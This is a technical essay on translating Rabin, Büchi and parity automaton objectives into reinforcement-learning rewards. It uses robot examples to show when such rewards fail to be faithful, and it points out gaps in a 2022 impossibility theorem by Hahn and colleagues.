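The other environment also has four cells, but its requirement, $(\mathsf{G}\,\neg b) \land (\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\, g)$, needs only one Rabin pair. The requirement is to never enter the $b$ cell and to visit a $g$ cell infinitely often. From the start cell, the robot can shuttle forever to a $g$ cell and back, or it can gamble. Gambling takes it to another $g$ cell, where it can stay, with probability $p$, and to the $b$ cell with probability $1-p$.

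The automaton has two states, *safe* and *trap*, and moves permanently to *trap* once the robot has been in the $b$ cell. A transition is green when the robot leaves or stays in a $g$ cell while the automaton is in *safe*. No transition is red, because a run that violates the requirement stops producing green ones. The reward is therefore 1 for each green transition and 0 for all others, with no penalty to adjust.

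| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 1 | $1/2$ |
| Gamble, then stay | $p$ | $p$ |

The shuttling robot makes a green transition every second step. With probability $p$, the gambling robot makes one at every step, and otherwise it never makes one. For any $p$ above 1/2, the learner gambles. With $p = 0.8$, it accepts a 20% chance of permanent failure to make green transitions more often than required.

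Discounting does not change this. From the start, shuttling is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$ and gambling is worth $p\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so gambling is worth more whenever $p > 1/(1+\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p = 0.8$, the values are about 4.7 and 7.2. The threshold for $p$ is about 0.53 here and falls towards 0.5 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the high discount factors that the 2014 theorem requires make the problem slightly worse.

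The possible loss grows with the length of the round trip to the safe $g$ cell. If the trip takes ten steps, as in the first section's example, the learner gambles whenever $p$ exceeds 0.1.

Here the error is in a later part of the proof, which is meant to rule out policies that may stop visiting green states. The argument is that a satisfying policy would have a higher value from a state where such a policy has got stuck. But a satisfying policy may never enter that state, and may be unable to recover if placed there. Once the automaton is in *trap*, every policy has value 0, so the satisfying policy's value is no higher.

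### Choosing a pair and counting visits are separate faults

In the grid with two acceptable cells, the translation fails because the designer has to choose a pair before the run starts, but the right pair depends on where the robot lands. The frequency of green transitions does not contribute to the failure, because a robot that has settled makes one at every step. Even a learner that could maximise the exact probability of satisfying the chosen pair would end up with $1/(2-p)$ or $1/(1+p)$.

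The grid with the gamble has only one pair, so the designer cannot choose the wrong one. The translation fails because the long-run average measures how often green transitions occur, while the requirement is only that they keep occurring. This difference is harmless when every policy being compared is certain to satisfy the requirement, but it can favor a risky policy when taking the risk can make green transitions more frequent.

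A designer might try to fix the gamble by making every transition in *trap* red. This does not change which runs the automaton accepts. The gambling robot's average becomes $p - (1-p)R$, so the learner shuttles if the penalty $R$ exceeds 1.5 when $p = 0.8$, or 49 when $p = 0.99$.

This fix depends on the automaton being able to recognise the failure when it happens. Suppose the requirement is only $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\, g$, and the cell that the gamble risks is an ordinary one without a label or an exit. An automaton with a single state now suffices, and its acceptance condition is a Büchi condition: transitions from $g$ cells must recur. No transition is a violation in itself, since the shuttling robot also spends half its time in a cell without a label. Let $x$ be the reward for a transition from a $g$ cell and $y$ the reward for any other. The gambling robot's average exceeds the shuttling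 robot's by

$$px + (1-p)y - \frac{x+y}{2} = \left(p - \tfrac12\right)(x-y).$$

For $p$ above 1/2, the gamble therefore has the higher value whenever visits to $g$ give more reward than other steps. Giving them less reward than other steps would reverse the order, but then a robot that could avoid $g$ altogether would do so.

A Büchi condition is a Rabin condition with one pair and no red transitions, so this fault affects both and cannot explain why Rabin automata in particular are hard to translate into rewards. For Büchi conditions, the fault can be repaired if each accepting transition has a small probability of ending the run in an extra state that gives the reward, so that taking accepting transitions more often no longer increases the reward. Büchi conditions also involve no choice between pairs. Hahn and colleagues therefore replaced Rabin automata with Büchi automata that have limited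 nondeterminism. On both grids, their learner found policies that succeed with probability 1.

The 2014 reward is still available for experiments in *Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021), a tool that learns policies under various reward translations and then computes their actual satisfaction probabilities with a model checker. Version 1.0 includes the 2014 scheme with a warning that it "may produce sub-optimal strategies". The paper describes all the other included schemes as faithful, which can only refer to the translations from automata, since the list also includes rewards that users write by hand in the model file. Version 1.0 accepts only Rabin conditions with one pair, so users can reproduce the gamble directly but not the failure caused by choosing between two pairs.

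## A robot with two routes, and why no reward on its Rabin automaton works

The 2014 translation is only one way of turning green and red states into numbers, but for some Rabin automata no other choice of numbers works either. The robot below is a made-up example that allows a proof by hand, but its automaton closely resembles a three-state one in the 2022 paper by Hahn and colleagues.

### An automaton that forgets the last route

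A robot leaves a dock by the left or the right route, completes its round, returns to the dock and leaves again, forever. The requirement is that from some time on it uses only one route:

$$(\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg \textit{left}) \lor (\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg \textit{right}).$$

Either route will do, and the robot may change routes a hundred times at the beginning, as long as the changes eventually stop.

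The automaton has three states, *dock*, *left* and *right*, and simply follows the robot. It has two Rabin pairs:

| Pair | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Only right trips from some time on | *left* | *right* |
| Only left trips from some time on | *right* | *left* |

If the robot alternates between the routes forever, *left* and *right* both recur. Each pair then has a recurring red state, so the automaton rejects the run.

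Whenever the robot is back at the dock, the automaton is in *dock*, whichever route the robot just took. A memoryless reward depends only on the automaton's current step. There are four possible steps, from *dock* to *left* and back and from *dock* to *right* and back, so a designer can choose only four numbers. Since every trip is a step out and a step back, the long-run average depends only on two sums, the reward $x$ for a whole left trip and the reward $y$ for a whole right trip. A bonus for arriving at the dock, for example, adds the same amount to both.

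### With a free choice of route, a reward exists

If the robot can choose either route at every departure, the designer can set $x = 1$ and $y = 0$. The best positional policy is then to go left every time, which satisfies the requirement. This reward is faithful among positional policies, but it ranks always going right last, even though that policy is just as acceptable.

The designer cannot make both constant policies optimal while making alternation worse. Skalse and Abate prove that, with discounted rewards, a designer can decide only which actions are optimal in each state. At the dock, either only left is optimal, only right is optimal, or both are. If both are, every policy is optimal, including alternation. Abel and colleagues give a similar example of a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever one it picks. No Markov reward makes the four constant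 policies strictly better than all others.

Favouring one route works at this dock because the favoured route is always available. In some buildings, it is not.

### Two buildings that need opposite rewards

In building R, the first trip decides all later ones. If the robot first goes right, it can go right every time. If it first goes left, the doors force it to alternate routes forever. In building L the directions are reversed, so a robot that first goes left can keep going left, and one that first goes right has to alternate.

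In building R, the robot should go right. Always going right averages $y$ per trip and alternating averages $(x+y)/2$, so a faithful reward needs

$$y > \frac{x+y}{2}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad y > x.$$

In building L, the robot should go left, so a faithful reward needs

$$x > \frac{x+y}{2}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad x > y.$$

Each building has a suitable reward, but no single reward works for both. The automaton's state doesn't distinguish the buildings, because it is *dock* at every departure in both.

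This does not yet rule out a translation in Hahn and colleagues' sense, because their definition lets the parameters depend on the environment. The designer could use $y > x$ in building R and $x > y$ in building L. To exclude this, we can combine the buildings into a single environment, where a fair coin toss at the start sends the robot to one of them. Then $x$ and $y$ each have a single value across both buildings. The robot can see which building it is in, so it can still satisfy the requirement with probability 1.

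| In building R | In building L | Satisfaction probability | Average per trip | With $x=1$, $y=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always right | always left | 1 | $(x+y)/2$ | 0.75 |
| alternate | alternate | 0 | $(x+y)/2$ | 0.75 |
| always right | alternate | 0.5 | $(x+3y)/4$ | 0.625 |
| alternate | always left | 0.5 | $(3x+y)/4$ | 0.875 |

The policy that always satisfies the requirement and the one that never does have the same average reward for all values of $x$ and $y$. Whenever the first maximises the reward, so does the second, so no reward is faithful. Letting the parameters approach a limit doesn't help, because the two averages remain equal. If $x$ and $y$ differ, the learner acts correctly in one building and alternates in the other, so it satisfies the requirement with probability 0.5 when it could have achieved 1.

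The argument covers all policies, including those that use history or chance, because the robot has only one real decision to make in each building.

The argument also works with chance in place of the doors. In one environment, "go right" always works, while "go left" leads to either route with probability 0.5 on each trip. In another, the two actions are swapped. A robot that keeps choosing the action with the random outcome will, with probability 1, use both routes forever. It averages $(x+y)/2$, so the same two inequalities follow. These environments have the same states, actions and labels, and differ only in their transition probabilities. The definition in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* does not allow a translation to depend on those probabilities. Under that definition, rewards on this automaton's steps are ruled out even without randomness.

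### The same robot with discounted rewards

A discounted sum takes account of the order of the trips, so it might seem able to penalise alternation. Let $d$ be the discount per trip. If each trip takes two steps, $d = \gamma^2$, and the reward $r$ for a trip is the reward for the first step plus $\gamma$ times the reward for the second. From here on, $x$ and $y$ are these discounted trip rewards. If everything after a trip is worth $V$, then the trip and everything after it are together worth

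$$r + dV.$$

Always going left is worth $V_L = x/(1-d)$, and always going right is worth $V_R = y/(1-d)$. Since $x = (1-d)V_L$, a left trip turns $V$ into

$$x + dV = (1-d)\,V_L + d\,V,$$

which is a weighted average of $V_L$ and $V$. With $d = 0.9$, each left trip moves the value a tenth of the way towards $V_L$, and each right trip moves it a tenth of the way towards $V_R$. No sequence of trips can therefore end up with a value outside the range between $V_L$ and $V_R$. For alternation that starts with a left trip, the value is

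$$\frac{x + dy}{1-d^2} = \frac{V_L + d\,V_R}{1+d}.$$

Suppose $d = 0.9$, a left trip pays 1 and a right trip pays 0.5. The values are:

| Behaviour | Meets the requirement | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | yes | 10 |
| Alternate, starting left | no | 7.63 |
| Alternate, starting right | no | 7.37 |
| Always right | yes | 5 |

In building R, the robot can always go right, which is worth 5, or alternate between left and right, starting with left, which is worth 7.63. It alternates, so it is certain to violate the requirement. In building L, it correctly goes left. Swapping the two rewards would only move the mistake to building L.

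A higher discount factor does not help. With $d = 0.99$, the two constant policies are worth 100 and 50, and the policy that alternates, starting with left, is worth about 75.1.

With discounting, the coin toss also makes the correct policy tie with the worst one, which alternates in both buildings. Not counting the step for the toss, the correct policy is worth $(5+10)/2$ on average and alternating is worth $(7.63+7.37)/2$, both equal to 7.5. The tie is exact for all values of $x$, $y$ and $d$, because alternation starts with a left trip in building R and a right trip in building L, so its two values add up to $V_L + V_R$. The learner again prefers a policy that is correct in only one building, since alternating in R and always going left in L is worth about 8.82.

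### Paying the same for both routes

If $x = y = 1$, the reward treats both routes alike, as the requirement does, but every sequence of trips averages 1 per trip and has a discounted value of 10 at $d = 0.9$. Alternating between the routes therefore maximises the reward but satisfies the requirement with probability 0, so the reward is not faithful.

In practice, the result depends on how the learner breaks ties. If it always takes the first action on its list, and that action is "left", it behaves correctly in building L and alternates forever in building R. In Hahn and colleagues' 2018 paper, the tool Mungojerrie instead chooses uniformly at random among all actions it has found equally good. Their reward translation needs such a rule for other reasons, but at the dock with a free choice and equal rewards, the robot would choose a route at random before every trip and so keep changing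 routes forever with probability 1.

Making the rewards slightly unequal breaks the ties, but always in favour of the same route. With $x = 1$ and $y = 0.99$, the robot in building R still gets more reward by alternating, which averages 0.995 per trip, than by behaving correctly, which averages 0.99.

### Other ways of adding up the rewards

To be faithful in both buildings, a reward would have to make alternation worth less than always going left and also less than always going right. The other aggregators that Hahn and colleagues list do not allow this either:

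- The discount may differ between the routes. Each trip still moves the value towards that of always taking its own route, only by a different fraction, so alternation stays between the two constant policies.
- Each trip may have a small chance of ending the run with a final payment. This device repaired the gamble in the previous section, but here the value of a trip again has the form $r + dV$, where $d$ is the probability that the run continues.
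- The designer may divide the total reward by a total cost, such as time. If a left trip costs $c$ and a right trip costs $c'$, alternation earns $(x+y)/(c+c')$, which lies between $x/c$ and $y/c'$.
- The aggregator may be the lowest reward that keeps recurring. Alternation then scores as low as the worse of the two constant policies, but no lower.

An older result about games gives the same conclusion for averages and discounted sums. *Two-Player Perfect-Information Shift-Invariant Submixing Stochastic Games Are Half-Positional* (Gimbert and Kelmendi, 2014) recalls that when one player maximises such a payoff and an opponent minimises it, both have optimal positional strategies. Suppose the opponent chooses the route each time the robot is at the dock and wants the robot's reward to be as low as possible. The opponent then has an optimal strategy that always takes the same route, so alternation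 cannot be worth less than both constant policies.

A specially built aggregator could return 1 if only one kind of trip recurs and 0 if both do. It would be faithful here, but only because it checks the requirement itself. Learning algorithms for averages or discounted sums would also no longer apply.

### The missing piece of information

The reward would need to depend on whether this trip differs from the last one. A robot that alternates routes for 100 trips changes routes 99 times, while one that makes 50 left trips and then 50 right trips changes only once. Each of the four automaton steps occurs 50 times in both cases, so without discounting both robots earn $50x + 50y$, whatever $x$ and $y$ are. Discounting makes the reward depend on when a left trip happens, but still not on which trip came before it.

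No choice of reward values can make the reward depend on the previous route, because each value belongs to a step, and the step from *dock* to *left* is the same after a left trip as after a right trip. The designer may tune the values to the environment, but they stay fixed during the run. A reward that changed with the previous route would need memory beyond the automaton to store that route.

One bit of memory, recording the previous route, is enough in this example. If a trip earns −1 when its route differs from the previous one and 0 otherwise, both constant policies average 0 and alternation averages −1. The robot then goes right in building R and left in building L, and the coin toss makes no difference.

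The dock matters because the automaton's state there does not record which route the robot last took. Hahn and colleagues' first example has a similar requirement, that a sequence of letters eventually contains only *a* or only *b*, but its automaton has two states that record the last letter. A change of letter moves this automaton from one state to the other, so a reward on its steps could penalise the change. The robot's automaton passes through *dock* between any two trips, so no single step corresponds to a change of route.

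A Rabin automaton doesn't need to store the order of events because its pairs depend only on what recurs. Hahn and colleagues note that, with acceptance marks on transitions, a Rabin automaton for their example needs only one state, while the smallest deterministic parity automaton needs two. The second state can store the last letter, so that a change of letter can have its own priority. Another repair is to let the robot commit to a route and have the automaton record that choice. The 2022 theorem extends the argument from this robot to a class of automata.

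## The 2022 impossibility theorem and the automata it rules out

In 2018, Hahn and colleagues refuted one reward for Rabin automata. Their 2022 theorem is meant to rule out every memoryless reward for any automaton that fails a test. The test sorts the sets of automaton states that can recur together into accepting and rejecting sets. An automaton fails if a union of accepting sets can be rejecting or if a union of rejecting sets can be accepting. The dock automaton from the previous section fails. But the published proof has two gaps, and one of them makes the theorem wrong about an automaton in the 2022 paper.

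### Sets of states that recur together

Hahn and colleagues call a set of states eventual if some infinite input makes exactly those states recur. The dock automaton has three eventual sets:

- {*dock*, *left*}, when the robot eventually makes only left trips. This set is accepting.
- {*dock*, *right*}, when it eventually makes only right trips. This set is accepting too.
- {*dock*, *left*, *right*}, when it uses both routes forever. This set is rejecting.

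The set {*left*, *right*} is not eventual, because the robot always passes the dock between two trips.

A family of eventual sets is closed under union if it contains every eventual set that is a union of some of its members. The accepting sets of the dock automaton are not closed under union, because the union of the first two is the third, which is rejecting. The rejecting sets are closed because there is only one. The definition includes unions of more than two sets because three sets can form a ring, where the union of all three is an eventual set but the union of any two is not. A family is upward closed, which is a stronger property, if it contains every eventual superset of each of its members.

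Closure under union determines which acceptance conditions an automaton can have without new states. A Muller condition, the most general kind, lists the accepting sets. The paper's first theorem is that one can rewrite a Muller condition as Rabin pairs on the same states exactly when the rejecting sets are closed under union.

Rabin conditions have this property because every Rabin pair rejects any union of rejecting sets. If one of the sets contains a red state, so does the union, and the pair rejects it. If none does, then none contains a green state either, since the pair would accept a set with a green state and no red state. The union therefore has no green state, and the pair rejects it.

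For the other direction, Hahn and colleagues construct one pair for each accepting set $E$. All states outside $E$ are red, and the green states are those in $E$ that belong to no rejecting subset of $E$. There is at least one green state, because otherwise the rejecting subsets would together make up $E$, and closure would make $E$ rejecting. For {*dock*, *left*}, *right* is red and the other two states are green.

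### What the definition requires of a reward

Definition 8 in the paper makes "memoryless translation" precise. A designer has to choose one function that assigns a reward, possibly a random one, to each step of the automaton. The function may also have parameters. Write $p(\sigma)$ for the satisfaction probability of a policy $\sigma$ and $V(\sigma)$ for its expected aggregate reward. For every MDP and every two policies, the definition requires that

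$$p(\sigma_1) < p(\sigma_2)$$

holds exactly when, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, some parameter values give

$$V(\sigma_1) < V(\sigma_2) + \varepsilon.$$

Definition 8 is most sensibly read as requiring the rewards to approximately reproduce the ranking of all policies (see the first section). This is stricter than the condition of Alur and colleagues, which covers only the best policies. On this reading, Definition 8 excludes a reward of 1 for left trips and 0 for right trips at the dock, even when the agent can choose its route freely, because alternating would score higher than always going right.

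The paper is inconsistent about what the reward may depend on. In the formal definition, the inputs are the automaton state before the step, the letter, the automaton state after the step and the parameters. The surrounding text describes the reward as depending only on the automaton's state. This difference matters for the paper's first example but not for the dock automaton.

### Mixing two optimal policies

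The theorem is about convex aggregators, which Hahn and colleagues define by mixing policies step by step. In an even mixture of two policies, the agent tosses a fair coin at every step to decide which policy to follow, rather than tossing it once at the start and following the chosen policy forever.

A policy is stationary if its choice of action, which may be random, depends only on the current state. An aggregator is convex if, in every MDP, any mixture of optimal stationary policies is also optimal, where "optimal" means best from every state. Discounted sums have this property because a stationary policy is optimal for a discounted sum exactly when it takes only the best actions in each state, and a mixture of two such policies also takes only those actions.

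Theorem 3 reads: if a deterministic automaton has a memoryless translation to a convex aggregator, then its accepting sets and its rejecting sets are both closed under union. The proof uses a test environment with one state for each combination of labels, where the learner can move from any state to any other. The learner can therefore produce any sequence of labels it likes. The argument for accepting sets is as follows:

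1. Take accepting sets $E_1, \dots, E_n$ whose union is eventual. For each set there is a stationary policy that makes the run settle in exactly that set, so its satisfaction probability is 1.
2. Since the translation preserves the ranking, each of these policies has the highest possible reward, up to $\varepsilon$.
3. Since the aggregator is convex, their mixtures have the highest possible reward too.
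4. Since the translation preserves the ranking, the mixtures also satisfy the requirement with probability 1.
5. Some of the mixtures visit every state in the union infinitely often, so the union must be accepting.

For rejecting sets, the same argument uses the lowest reward in place of the highest.

At the dock, if "always left" and "always right" both maximise the discounted reward, then so does choosing between them by coin toss before every trip, even though this violates the requirement with probability 1.

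Corollary 1 applies the theorem to Rabin automata, whose accepting sets need not be closed under union, although their rejecting sets always are. At least one Rabin automaton therefore has no memoryless translation to any convex aggregator.

### Reversing the reward

The paper also gives a second argument, which negates the rewards instead of mixing policies. If the rewards reproduce the ranking of all policies, multiplying every reward by −1 reverses that ranking. A learner that maximises the negated reward would find the policy most likely to violate the requirement.

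Suppose this learner is at the dock and can choose either route. It violates the requirement only if it takes both routes infinitely often, which is a Streett condition. It has only two positional policies in the product, always left and always right, and neither violates the requirement. Alternating between the routes does, but the learner would have to remember which one it took last. Discounted rewards always have an optimal positional policy, even when negated, so one of the two constant policies would be best under the negated reward, when alternating should be. Therefore no memoryless reward can reproduce the ranking.

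Corollary 2 generalises this. If a memoryless translation exists, both the automaton and its complement, which accepts exactly the runs that the automaton rejects, have optimal positional policies in the product. The printed statement omits this condition, but the corollary is false without it, as the dock example shows.

Streett automata fail more directly because meeting their requirement can require memory in the product, which a learner that finds only positional policies cannot provide. Rabin automata had looked more promising because such memory is never needed to meet their requirement, only to violate it.

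The argument depends on the full ranking, because negating the reward proves nothing under the weaker condition of Alur and colleagues. If the reward is −1 for a left trip and 0 for a right trip, the best policy always goes right, which satisfies the requirement. Ruling out rewards that are faithful only in the weaker sense requires the two buildings from the previous section.

### Eight acceptance conditions

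Hahn and colleagues summarise their results in a table of eight conditions. Four of them have not come up so far:

- A co-Büchi condition marks a set of states that must stop recurring.
- A generalised Büchi condition has several marked sets, and each must contain a recurring state.
- A generalised co-Büchi condition also has several marked sets, and at least one of them must stop recurring entirely.
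- A weak automaton is a Büchi automaton in which, within any group of states that can all reach each other, either all states are marked or none are.

| Condition | Accepting sets closed | Rejecting sets closed | Positional policies suffice to satisfy it | Positional policies suffice to violate it | Memoryless translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | upward | upward | yes | yes | yes |
| Büchi | upward | under union | yes | yes | yes |
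| Co-Büchi | under union | upward | yes | yes | yes |
| Parity | under union | under union | yes | yes | yes |
| Generalised Büchi | upward | no condition | no | yes | no |
| Generalised co-Büchi | no condition | upward | yes | no | no |
| Streett | under union | no condition | no | yes | no |
| Rabin | no condition | under union | yes | no | no |

Parity conditions pass this test because the highest priority in a union of sets is the highest priority in one of those sets. If the sets' highest priorities are all odd or all even, the union's highest priority has the same parity. A union of accepting sets is therefore accepting, and a union of rejecting sets is rejecting.

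A generalised Büchi condition fails for the opposite reason to the dock. Suppose a guard must visit two posts infinitely often, and the paths to both start from the same gate. Visiting only the north post or only the south post violates the condition, but visiting both satisfies it. The rejecting sets are therefore not closed under union. A positional policy always takes the same path from the gate, so the guard needs to remember which post is due next. Adding that information to the automaton's state turns the condition into an ordinary Büchi condition, which passes.

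The dock requirement can be written as a generalised co-Büchi condition because it requires either *left* or *right* to stop recurring. It therefore fails in two rows of the table, as a Rabin condition and as this simpler type.

A "no" in the last column applies to the class as a whole, so some automata in that class can still have a memoryless translation. For example, a Rabin condition with one pair is also a parity condition, with priority 2 for red states, 1 for other green states and 0 for the rest. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) translates such conditions into discounted rewards, even for games against an opponent. The opponent's goal of violating the condition is a Rabin condition with two pairs, so positional policies suffice for both sides.

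### The long-run average is not convex

The paper calls all of its listed aggregators convex, including the long-run average. A small example, which is not in the paper, contradicts this.

An environment has two states, A and B. In each, the learner can stay for a reward of 1 or switch to the other state for a reward of 0. The policy "go to A and stay" has a long-run average reward of 1 from either state, because at most one step has a reward of 0. The same is true of "go to B and stay", so both policies are optimal. An even mixture of the two stays with probability 1/2 at every step, so its average reward is 1/2.

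Discounting avoids the problem because the first switch lowers the return. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying in A forever is worth 10, while going to B and staying there is worth 9. "Go to B and stay" is therefore not optimal from A, so convexity does not imply that mixtures containing it are optimal.

Average reward is reward per cost when every step costs 1, so reward per cost is not convex either. The limit inferior, the lowest reward that keeps recurring, drops from 1 to 0 in the same example. Theorem 3 therefore does not apply to these three aggregators, although the paper's conclusion lists average reward among the cases where direct translation is impossible.

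This conclusion is still correct for the dock automaton. The calculation with two buildings covers averages and doesn't use convexity. The argument with negated rewards also works, because minimising a long-run average never requires more than a positional policy.

### Two nearly optimal policies with a bad mixture

The other gap is in step 3 of the proof. Convexity is a property of exactly optimal policies, but Definition 8 only guarantees that the policies in step 2 are optimal up to $\varepsilon$, and mixing two nearly optimal policies can give a very bad one.

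In the paper's first example, the letters must eventually be all *a* or all *b*. The automaton is in $q_0$ after an *a* and in $q_1$ after a *b*. Its accepting sets are $\{q_0\}$ and $\{q_1\}$, but their union is rejecting, so by Theorem 3 no memoryless translation to a convex aggregator exists.

But if the reward can depend on transitions, as the formal definition allows, the following one works. Each time the automaton stays in the same state, the run ends with probability 0.0001, and if it ends, the policy receives a reward of 1. Each time the automaton changes state, the run ends with probability 0.01, without a reward. A policy's score is the probability that it eventually receives the reward.

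| Policy, when the learner can choose every letter | Satisfies the requirement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always *a* | yes | 1 from $q_0$, 0.99 from $q_1$ |
| Always *b* | yes | 0.99 from $q_0$, 1 from $q_1$ |
| Even mixture | no | about 0.01 |

The mixture stays half the time, so at each step it is paid with probability 0.00005 and ends without payment with probability 0.005. The chance that the payment comes first is

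$$\frac{0.00005}{0.00005 + 0.005} \approx 0.0099.$$

Neither constant policy is optimal from both states. The best policy repeats the last letter and scores 1 from either state. "Always *a*" scores only 0.01 less, because it changes the automaton's state at most once. The mixture changes the state at every second step on average, taking the same small risk each time, and a run without any changes would take about 10,000 steps to be rewarded. Since every step can end the run, the score behaves like a discounted sum and is convex in the exact sense. The proof fails only because it applies convexity to policies that are not quite optimal.

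The reward also works in other environments and for policies that use history. Let $w$ be the probability of being rewarded when the state stays the same, and $l$ the probability of ending without reward when it changes. A run with $N$ changes in total is rewarded with probability at least $(1-l)^N$, which approaches 1 as $l$ shrinks. If the changes never stop and $w$ is small enough compared with $l$, the run will very probably end without reward. For any given policy, we can therefore bring the score as close to the satisfaction probability as we like. This is enough for Definition 8, because it allows the parameters to be chosen after the two policies.

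If the reward depends only on the automaton's state, the theorem holds for this example. The designer can then set only one reward for $q_0$ and one for $q_1$, so changing letters forever has a value between those of the two constant policies, as in the dock example.

The complement argument does not exclude the two-state automaton. To violate the requirement, the learner must produce both letters infinitely often, and a positional policy in the product can do this by heading for a *b* when the automaton is in $q_0$ and for an *a* when it is in $q_1$. Casares (2025), in *Transition-Based vs Stated-Based Acceptance for Automata over Infinite Words*, gives the corresponding result for games. If every state is coloured *a* or *b* and one player wants to see both colours infinitely often, both players have optimal positional strategies, although no parity condition expresses this goal. Closure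 of both families under union is therefore sufficient for positional policies on both sides, but not necessary.

In November 2025, the publisher's page for the paper by Hahn and colleagues showed no correction. The University of Liverpool's repository, where they deposited the accepted manuscript in August 2022, lists no later version.

### Loops that share a state

A loop is a set of transitions that an automaton can follow repeatedly. The accepting loops of the dock automaton share the state *dock*. Those of the two-state automaton share no state, so a reward can penalise the transitions between them.

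The calculation with the two buildings extends to every automaton in which two accepting loops share a state and their union is rejecting. Trips around the two loops take the place of left and right trips. The discounted value of alternating is again at least that of the worse loop alone, so in one of the two buildings the learner has no reason to avoid alternating. Two rejecting loops with an accepting union cause the reverse problem, because alternating is never worth more than the better loop alone. The same holds for long-run averages. In these cases no memoryless reward is faithful, even if faithfulness concerns only the best policies.

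These are also the cases that matter for relabelling an automaton. *On the Minimisation of Transition-Based Rabin Automata* (2021) proves that one can put a Rabin condition on an automaton's transitions exactly when the union of any two rejecting loops that share a state is also rejecting. Streett conditions are the complements of Rabin conditions, so they require the union of any two accepting loops that share a state to be accepting. *From Muller to Parity and Rabin Automata* (2023) gives tests of this kind for parity conditions too, which require both properties.

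These results and the calculation for two buildings together give a corrected version of the theorem for rewards on transitions. If the automaton's transitions can be given a parity condition, the parity translation in the next section provides a reward. If not, no memoryless reward is faithful under discounted sums or long-run averages. The two-state automaton can be given such a condition, with priority 1 for staying and 2 for changing state, but the dock automaton cannot.

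The example behind Corollary 1 has three states, $q_0$, $q_1$ and $q_2$, and the only rejecting set contains all three. The dock automaton fits this description, with $q_0$ as the dock and the other two states as the routes. A ring in which the automaton can either stay in each state or move to the next would also fit, but a reward could penalise moving on, so the closure property alone would not prove the corollary. For discounted sums and averages, though, a single Rabin automaton without a faithful reward is enough to prove it, and the dock automaton is one.

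### Marks on states and marks on transitions

Hahn and colleagues define acceptance on states, as the field had done since the 1960s, but many newer results and tools define it on transitions. According to Casares, interest in transition-based acceptance has grown since 2019, when a minimisation problem turned out to be solvable in polynomial time with transition-based acceptance but NP-hard with state-based acceptance.

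An engineer can move marks from states to transitions without adding states by giving each transition the mark of the state it leaves. Moving marks from transitions to states can require new states, because a state with two differently marked transitions has to be split. In Casares's general construction, the new states also record the last transition taken. This turns an automaton with $|Q|$ states and $|\Delta|$ transitions into one with at most $|Q|\,|\Delta|$ states, plus the initial ones.

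Testing eventual sets of states can therefore give the wrong answer for automata with marks on transitions. The one-state Rabin automaton for the letter requirement has only one eventual set of states, so closure under union cannot fail. But its two accepting loops, one for *a* and one for *b*, share that state, and a run that takes both infinitely often is rejected. The designer again has only two numbers to choose, and the calculation for the dock applies. For these automata, the designer has to test loops of transitions instead.

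### The same requirement on another automaton

The theorem concerns the structure of a given automaton, so another automaton for the same requirement may have a faithful reward. For the robot at the dock, a two-state automaton can record the last route and ignore the time spent at the dock. It assigns priority 1 to repeating a route, 2 to changing it and 0 to being at the dock. This automaton has a faithful reward, whereas the dock automaton has no faithful reward despite having one more state.

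An engineer who already has the dock automaton can also extend it. The construction in *From Muller to Parity and Rabin Automata* copies each state only as many times as needed for a parity automaton that follows the original step by step. For the dock automaton, it gives two copies of *dock*, which store the missing bit, and one each of *left* and *right*, for four states in all. Other automata can grow much more. Hahn and colleagues note that translating Rabin automata into parity automata can increase their size by a factorial factor.

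At the same conference, *Alternating Good-for-MDPs Automata*, by Hahn, Perez and colleagues, described the other established fix, which replaces the Rabin automaton with a good-for-MDPs Büchi automaton. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* later proved that every omega-regular requirement can be translated faithfully into average reward if the reward may use finite memory. The designer still has to choose an automaton or a reward machine that stores the right information.

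## Büchi and parity automata, where added memory makes the reward faithful

The dock automaton has no faithful reward because its state contains too little information. An enlarged automaton can store a fact about the past, such as the route of the last trip. It can also store the robot's decision to commit to one route. The robot chooses when to commit, and the automaton rejects the run if the robot ever takes the other route afterwards. With a stored decision, a Büchi condition is enough, and Hahn and colleagues published a faithful reward for Büchi conditions in 2018.

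### Committing to one route

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata*, give a recipe that works for every deterministic Rabin automaton. For an automaton with $k$ pairs:

1. Make $k+1$ copies of the automaton, numbered 0 to $k$. The run starts in copy 0, which has no accepting states.
2. At each step in copy 0, let the learner either stay in copy 0 or move to copy $i$, which commits it to pair $i$. No transition leads from there to any other copy.
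3. In copy $i$, make the green states of pair $i$ accepting. After a red state of pair $i$, send the run to a failure state that it can never leave.

An automaton with $n$ states grows to $n(k+1)+1$ states. The dock automaton has three states and two pairs, so the new one has ten.

| Copy | Left trip | Right trip |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted | allowed, not accepting | allowed, not accepting |
| Committed to right | leads to failure | accepting |
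| Committed to left | accepting | leads to failure |

A robot that alternates between routes forever cannot produce an accepting run. It visits no accepting state before it commits, and once it commits, its next trip by the other route leads to failure.

On the old automaton, buildings R and L needed opposite rewards. On the new one, the designer can reward a right or left trip only after the robot has committed to that direction. The robot commits to the right in building R and to the left in building L, so the rewards needed for the two buildings no longer conflict.

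Mixing policies is now harmless too. Suppose the robot can choose either route freely, so that one optimal policy commits to the left and another to the right. If the robot flips a coin at each step to choose which policy to follow, the coin determines which commitment it makes. An optimal policy has to be best from every state, so even the policy that would have committed to the left goes right once the automaton is in the copy committed to right. The two policies therefore agree after the commitment, and the mixture satisfies the requirement with probability 1.

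The method also works in the grid with two acceptable cells, because the robot sees where it lands before it commits to a pair.

### Guesses that cost the learner nothing

The new automaton is nondeterministic because the labels do not determine when it leaves copy 0. The learner has to make that choice, which is safe if the automaton is good for MDPs. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) defines this to mean that, in every finite MDP, the best probability of an accepting run in the product equals the best probability of satisfying the requirement.

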